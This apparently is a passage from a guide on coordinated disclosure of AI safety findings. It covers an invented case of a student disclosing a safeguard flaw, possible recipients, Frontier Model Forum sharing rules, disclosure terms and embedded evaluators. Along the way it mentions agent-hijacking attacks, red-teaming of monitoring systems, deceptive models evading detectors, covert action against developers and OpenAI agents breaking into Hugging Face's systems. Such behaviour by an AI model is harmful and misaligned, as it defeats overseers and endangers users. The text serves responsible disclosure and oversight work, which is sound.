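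Interpretability has no settled norms for coordinated disclosure. A reasonable starting point might be to give the developer 30 days before publication for a weakness that a filter on a hosted model can cover, and 90 days for one that requires retraining. The researcher could extend either period if the developer shows real progress, and end it early if attackers start using the flaw or someone else publishes it.

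### An invented case with dates

On 1 March 2027, a doctoral student discovers a flaw in an open-weight model released by a company called Alder. One of the model's safeguards relies on an internal signal that does not appear for one type of dangerous request. She suspects that two hosted models, run by Birch and Cedar, have the same flaw, and she checks that both companies' terms allow small-scale safety testing.

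She writes 120 requests of the affected type, and Alder's safeguard fails for 98 of them. She then sends 60 of the requests to each hosted model. The safeguard fails nine times on Birch's model and twice on Cedar's. It never fails on either model for 60 similar requests that should produce the internal signal. The result for Birch is unlikely to be chance, but the result for Cedar easily could be. She withholds the other 60 requests to test any repair.

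| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | The student sends three private reports, with 7 June as her intended publication date. |
| 11 March | Alder and Birch acknowledge their reports. Cedar sends an automatic reply. |
| 17 March | Birch says it cannot reproduce the flaw after five attempts. |
| 22 March | Birch makes 50 attempts and reproduces it. The student writes to Cedar again. |
| 5 April | She asks the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles flaws affecting several companies, to contact Cedar. |
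| 26 April | Birch adds a filter. It stops all 60 reported requests, but seven of the 60 she held back still succeed. |
| 24 May | Birch improves the filter, and only one of the held-back requests succeeds. |
| 7 June | Alder has not finished its corrected model and asks for eight more weeks. Cedar has still not replied. |
| 24 June | Alder releases the corrected model. |
| 28 June | The student publishes her paper. |

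Each report lists the model and version, how she accessed it, the dates of her tests, the requests she sent and the number of failures. She also sends Alder her evidence about the model's activations and the code she used, since Alder's engineers can repeat that analysis directly. The reports to Birch and Cedar describe the mechanism as suspected. No report names the other two companies.

She says she plans to publish on 7 June but does not make her reports conditional on that date. This matters because Anthropic, for example, offers its safe harbour only for unconditional reports, and OpenAI has a similar rule for reports of security incidents. The date is 13 weeks away because Alder has to retrain its model. Birch needs only a filter and could have been ready sooner, but publishing then would have put Alder's users at risk.

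Birch's failure to reproduce the flaw on 17 March is not a sign of bad faith. If a flaw appears in 15% of attempts, five attempts will all miss it about 44% of the time, while 50 will almost certainly reveal it. The first filter is a more serious problem because Birch had apparently designed it around the reported examples. Neither side would have noticed this if the student had sent all her requests.

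On 7 June, she gives Alder three more weeks. Alder has shown her test results for the new model and agrees to warn the businesses that run the old one. An eight-week extension would have given other people five more weeks to find the flaw, and there was no evidence that Alder needed that long. She gives Cedar no extension because it has not said it is working on anything. If another group had published the mechanism in May, she would have brought her own date forward, because users would have needed the warning and the available remedies immediately.

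Before publishing, she takes legal advice about Cedar, whose policy forbids disclosing a vulnerability without its written permission. She decides not to name the company, because two failures in 60 attempts do not show that its model has the flaw, and naming it would direct attackers to a company that may not have investigated. In the paper, she reports the figures for an unnamed hosted model and calls them inconclusive.

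The paper explains which internal signal was missing, gives the failure rates before and after the repairs, and lists the affected versions and the dates of disclosure. It leaves out the requests and the code, which other researchers can ask to see. Old copies of Alder's model still have the weakness, and a skilled reader could probably write new requests from the explanation. She includes the explanation because developers of other open-weight models need it to check their own safeguards, and she cannot contact all of them privately.

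## Choosing a recipient and agreeing terms

The student in the hypothetical case could name the three companies whose models might have the flaw, but one never replied. Other findings have no obvious recipient, or would be worth money to the company best able to check them. Before sending any details, a researcher needs to compare the possible recipients and decide what to ask for in return.

### Four tests for a recipient

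A person or organisation is best placed to act on a finding if they pass four tests:

- They can verify the finding. For a closed model, this may require access to the model's internals.
- They can change something because of it, for example by repairing the model, adding a filter or warning users.
- They have a reason to make that change.
- The researcher can trust them not to misuse the finding or let it reach people who would.

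One weakness in a recipient can outweigh several strengths. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of confirming a flaw, a 90% chance of being able to repair it once confirmed, and a 40% chance of choosing to make the repair if able. The chance of a repair is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 29%. If the researcher also tells an evaluator whose opinion the developer respects, and this raises the chance of the developer choosing to act to 70%, the chance of a repair rises to about 50%, even though the evaluator could not repair the flaw alone. However, telling the evaluator adds the risk that it will leak the finding.

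The table applies the tests to the likeliest recipients.

| Recipient | Can they verify it? | What can they change? | Why would they act? | Main risk in telling them | Way in for a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the affected model | Yes | The model and its filters | To protect users and their own reputation | They may exploit a capability insight or keep a flaw quiet | Published reporting addresses |
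| Rival developer | On their own models | Their own models | They may have the same flaw | They may exploit a capability insight | Published reporting addresses |
| UK AI Security Institute | Often, if a company gives it access | Its tests and its advice to companies and government | Public safety is its job | The finding may travel within government | Ask for a contact first |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Often, if a company gives it access | Its tests and its advice to companies and government | National security is part of its work | The finding may travel within government | Ask for a contact first |
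| Independent evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research | If they have access to the model | Their tests and their advice to developers | Finding flaws is their job | They depend on developers for access | Ask for a contact first |
| Other interpretability researchers | Yes for open-weight models | Little, though they may devise a defence | Scientific interest and credit | They may publish first or work for a developer | Write to them directly |
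| Host of open-weight models | Seldom | The files and warnings on their site | To keep the site safe | Removing a file may advertise it | Report a particular file |

### What each recipient can do with a finding

The developer of the affected model is usually best able to verify and fix the problem. An outsider's finding can also influence how the developer assesses a model's risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists external research and outside experts among the sources for its risk assessments. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI invites experts to do formal third-party testing, so a researcher without an invitation still has to use the ordinary reporting addresses.

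Rival developers can test one another's models, at least from the outside. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the results. But that was an arrangement between two companies, and neither could fix the problems it found in the other's models. A rival is most useful to an outside researcher when its own models may have the same flaw.

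Government institutes can be very good at verification. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's experts first thought that nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and about half their attempts succeeded. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. If a lone researcher had reported the two vulnerabilities, the recipient might reasonably have called them harmless.

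The UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI credits both institutes with improving its products, though a company has reason to describe such partnerships favourably. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so they rely on its cooperation. They were also testing by arrangement, so an outsider can't infer from this work how either would treat a finding from a stranger. The sensible approach is to send a first message that doesn't reveal the finding, as for a private review, and ask who would read the details and whether the institute would report back.

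The researcher should also ask whether public-records law could force an institute to release the finding. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that companies need clearer guidance on when the government might have to disclose sensitive information they had volunteered (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He was speaking about companies, but an individual would face the same uncertainty with less legal help.

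Independent evaluators have technical skill and regular contact with people inside the developers. METR's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's work, includes two exercises in 2026 in which staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff found new vulnerabilities in both. Nearly all the evaluations and reviews on the list were arranged with a developer, and none appears to have started with a finding from a stranger. METR may well read such a finding, but researchers can't assume it will.

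An evaluator's failure to reproduce a flaw is also only weak evidence that the flaw is absent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. A researcher who knows the mechanism behind a flaw can suggest settings in which the flaw should appear.

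METR publishes enough about its security for outsiders to form a view. METR (2026) describes automatic monitoring for compromised accounts and security tests at least once a year. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A researcher therefore knows more about the risk of sending a finding to METR than to an organisation that discloses nothing, even if two incidents in a year sound bad.

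A researcher may not have to hand over the whole finding to have it verified. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a pilot at Google in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". With a similar arrangement, the student in the invented case could have measured how often a repaired model failed on her 60 held-back requests without giving the developer anything to train on. The company has to cooperate, so for now an individual is more likely to get such an arrangement through an evaluator.

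Other interpretability researchers are the best judges of a result on an open-weight model, and often the quickest to reply. They can't fix a developer's systems, but they may notice that the finding is wrong before others spend time on it. A host such as Hugging Face can take down a model whose safeguards someone has removed, or put a warning on its page, but taking down one would achieve little when the site already has thousands like it. A host is worth telling when the danger lies in particular files, for example when people are downloading a model that has a hidden backdoor.

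### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum looks like a natural recipient for a flaw that several companies share. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement on sharing safety information, which the Forum made public in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories:

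- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that compromise the safety, security or intended function of a frontier model. Jailbreaks and poisoned training data are examples.
- Threats concern attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, and include information about likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

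A method for suppressing refusal would clearly count as a vulnerability. An insight into how models learn, like the one behind H3, probably fits none of the categories, because "capabilities of concern" refers to dangerous things a model can do, not to general ways of improving models. That exclusion is desirable, because sharing the insight under the agreement would give it to six of the companies most able to use it. A deception detector is not a flaw, but a demonstration that deceptive models can evade a widely used test might qualify.

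The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. It says the exchanges helped members make their models safer, but gives no figures and does not describe any flaw that was fixed. Confidentiality may explain the lack of detail, but outsiders have only the Forum's statement as evidence of the improvement.

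The members also accept limits on how they may use shared information. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief, the Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. They include improving safeguards, finding weaknesses in a company's own systems, evaluating models and doing safety research. The brief does not explain how anyone would check that a company keeps to the list.

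Members may use shared information to develop safer models, for instance by generating artificial training data that addresses a known safety gap. A researcher who shares a jailbreak would want this, but with a detector it would allow a company to train against the detector and so spoil it as a test. The researcher therefore has to ask separately that nobody train on the detector, because even an honest company could do so under a "safety use only" condition.

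### Whether outsiders can use the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement restricts sharing to member firms. Its page *FMF Information Sharing* describes no way for an outsider to submit a finding, and the only contact listed on the Forum's site is a general enquiries address. In practice, an outsider has to report the finding to a member firm and ask it to pass the finding on.

This can work, as the Forum has already passed information from one company to the others. Before the agreement, it tried out briefings on work that members had published, including several jailbreaking vulnerabilities from Anthropic, and notified the relevant researchers at other firms. But a member has no published duty to forward an outsider's report, and the Forum does not promise to tell the outsider what happened. A researcher who wants to know has to get that promise from the member, and can make a specific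 request such as "Please tell me by 1 June whether you have shared this with the other members, and whether any of them confirmed it."

The Forum plans to try sharing with organisations outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI companies. The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would suit independent researchers better, if it is built.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse:

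- Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, usually voluntary, that aims to prevent future harm.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority after a defined kind of event. A law or an order usually requires it, and it normally goes from a company to the authority.
- Incident response is the work of containing an event and recovering from it, often under severe time pressure.

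Suppose a researcher finds a direction that disables a safeguard in a popular model. Telling the developer is information sharing. If criminals have already used the method to steal hospital records, the developer may have to report an incident. If the theft is still going on, somebody has to stop it, so the researcher should telephone or use an emergency security address instead of sending a careful report and waiting for a reply.

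Most interpretability findings arrive before any incident, and the Forum thinks voluntary channels handle near misses and early warnings better, so reporting laws do little for such findings. These laws matter to an outside researcher mainly when a finding reveals that a reportable event has already happened, because the developer then can't keep the matter entirely to itself. Telling the Forum would not count as telling the government, because the Forum said in slides for a US government workshop (2026) that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

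The Forum also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies would share less. That is probably true, but the Forum is an industry body, and its members benefit from keeping sharing separate from reporting. An outside researcher may prefer a system in which a serious warning eventually reaches an authority.

### Conflicts of interest

A developer's incentives depend on the kind of finding. If the finding is a weakness in a safeguard, the developer usually wants to fix it but may not want customers to know it existed. If the finding is an insight into how models learn, the developer profits most by using it secretly. If the finding is a detector, the developer benefits when its model passes, whether or not the model is honest. A researcher can therefore trust a company with one finding and have good reason to withhold another.

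In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information. The two people were anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

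Developers' fear of losing trade secrets is legitimate, but secrecy can also hide a safety problem. Another person told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. This overlap is especially likely in interpretability, where an explanation of why a safeguard fails may also reveal how the developer trained the model.

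Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and reviews of developers, as it explains in *Featured Research*, but developers supply it with model access and computing credits. When METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that no other change or cut mattered to their conclusions, and they stood by the findings. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. An evaluator with the same worry might hesitate to press a developer about a stranger's finding.

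Commercial ties can create a stronger conflict of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. Interpretability companies and academics may have similar ties, so researchers can fairly ask any recipient who pays them and whether they are negotiating with the developer.

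Researchers can reduce these conflicts by giving each recipient only what it needs. A developer's security team needs the failing requests and perhaps the mechanism, but not an unrelated observation about training speed. Sending the report to a second recipient with different interests, such as a government institute, makes it harder for the developer to ignore.

### Terms to ask for

A researcher can ask for five things. The wording below is only a starting point, and a valuable or dangerous finding justifies paying for legal advice.

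- Safety use only: "You will use this finding only to test and repair safeguards, and will not give it to staff who work on improving capabilities."
- Limited circulation: "You will share it only with people who need it for that work, and will ask me before telling another organisation."
- A reply by a set date: "You will tell me by 1 June whether you can reproduce the flaw and what you intend to do."
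- Credit: "You will name me in any public account of the flaw unless I ask you not to."
- Freedom to publish: "I may publish from 1 September. You may ask me to remove confidential information that came from you, and I may say that I removed something."

These terms bind the recipient only once it has accepted them. Conditions sent in the same email as the finding are only a request, because the recipient already has the finding. The terms therefore belong in the opening message, which reveals nothing important. Researchers who submit through a developer's bounty programme should also read its rules first, since those rules may contradict their own terms.

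Freedom to publish is the term that depends least on legal enforcement. A researcher who worked on downloaded weights can usually publish without anyone's permission, as long as they have not signed that freedom away. They can lose some of it if they accept an unreleased model or details of its training from the developer to help with the investigation, because the developer will reasonably want to check the paper for confidential information. A researcher who doesn't need this material should decline it.

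A missed reply date or missing credit is easy to notice but hardly worth a lawsuit. If the recipient doesn't reply by the agreed date, the practical remedy is to move to the next step in the plan, such as contacting a coordinator or publishing. If credit is missing, the researcher can use a dated record of the finding to correct the public account later.

Limits on circulation are as hard to enforce as any confidentiality agreement, and such agreements usually exempt anything the recipient already knew, discovers independently or must disclose by law. A large developer with its own interpretability team can easily claim that it already knew of a finding or discovered it independently, and the claim may be true.

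A ban on using the finding for capabilities is the hardest term to enforce, because outsiders can't see why a company changed its training. A company also has a legitimate reason to refuse a broad promise, since it could face a claim for using its own work if its staff made the same discovery a year later. Companies are more likely to accept a narrower promise, which might list the permitted uses, as the Forum does, name the team that will hold the finding, and expire after a year.

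If using a finding to improve capabilities would cause serious harm, the researcher should not rely on the recipient's promise not to use it that way. Nobody can check whether the recipient keeps the promise, so it adds little protection when the finding is worth millions of dollars to them.

### Why individuals have little bargaining power

Independent researchers lose most of their bargaining power when they send the details. They can still publish afterwards, but they may have hoped to avoid publication. The developer may also already know about the flaw, or expect another researcher to report it soon without conditions. Many researchers depend on the developer for an account, or hope for a job or a grant from people close to it.

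Established evaluators face the same imbalance. METR (2026) noted that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about the evaluation. METR accepted conditions to get access to a closed model and sensitive information. A researcher with a finding about an open-weight model needs neither, so they are better placed in this respect than a much larger organisation.

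Individuals can strengthen their position by acting with others. A university or an evaluator can co-sign the report, which makes it more awkward for the recipient to ignore. Researchers can also cite terms that others have demanded. In September 2026, evaluators published a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October.

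Sharing a finding through a friend inside the company is less dependable than it used to be. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff may now hesitate to discuss an outsider's finding informally. The researcher can protect a friend by asking only which official address to use.

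### What embedded evaluators have changed

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access closer to an employee's than a customer's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. In principle, an embedded evaluator could look inside a closed model for a mechanism that someone else had found in an open one, which outsiders can seldom do.

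Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted.

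Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. METR is in the top tier, and the others get less than it does. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio began, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models even from METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will generally try to share such details when a question requires them. Withholding the architecture could hinder interpretability work, since anyone tracing a circuit has to know how the model's parts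 connect.

Redactions can also remove important evidence. In November METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Telling readers that evidence is missing is better than omitting it silently, but they still cannot check the conclusions against that evidence.

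OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
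- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Critics replied that this was not the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes largely match those in Apollo's announcement. OpenAI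 says that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Goodfire's role is the most relevant to an independent researcher because its staff will study model internals that outsiders can't access. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Goodfire is also a company with a commercial interest in that relationship. It may be excellent at judging whether a finding is correct but still be the wrong recipient for one that would make training more efficient.

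Neither developer has announced any task that includes checking findings from outsiders. Confidentiality would also limit what an embedded team could say in reply, so an outsider who submits a finding may get no answer. METR's team at Anthropic is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, so it probably could not tell an outsider whether Claude has a particular flaw.

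Outsiders could still be useful to these teams. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If a public paper described a mechanism in an open-weight model and a test for it, Apollo could try that test on OpenAI's models without relying on what an employee had said. This would work only if the question fell within the four claims Apollo has agreed to assess.

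Individuals can also copy better terms from the new agreements. OpenAI has accepted that it may not demand redactions from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Anthropic has accepted that METR may publicly contest a redaction. A researcher negotiating with either company can ask for both conditions. The company would find it awkward to explain why someone who has received none of its confidential information should have less freedom to publish than an evaluator working in its offices.
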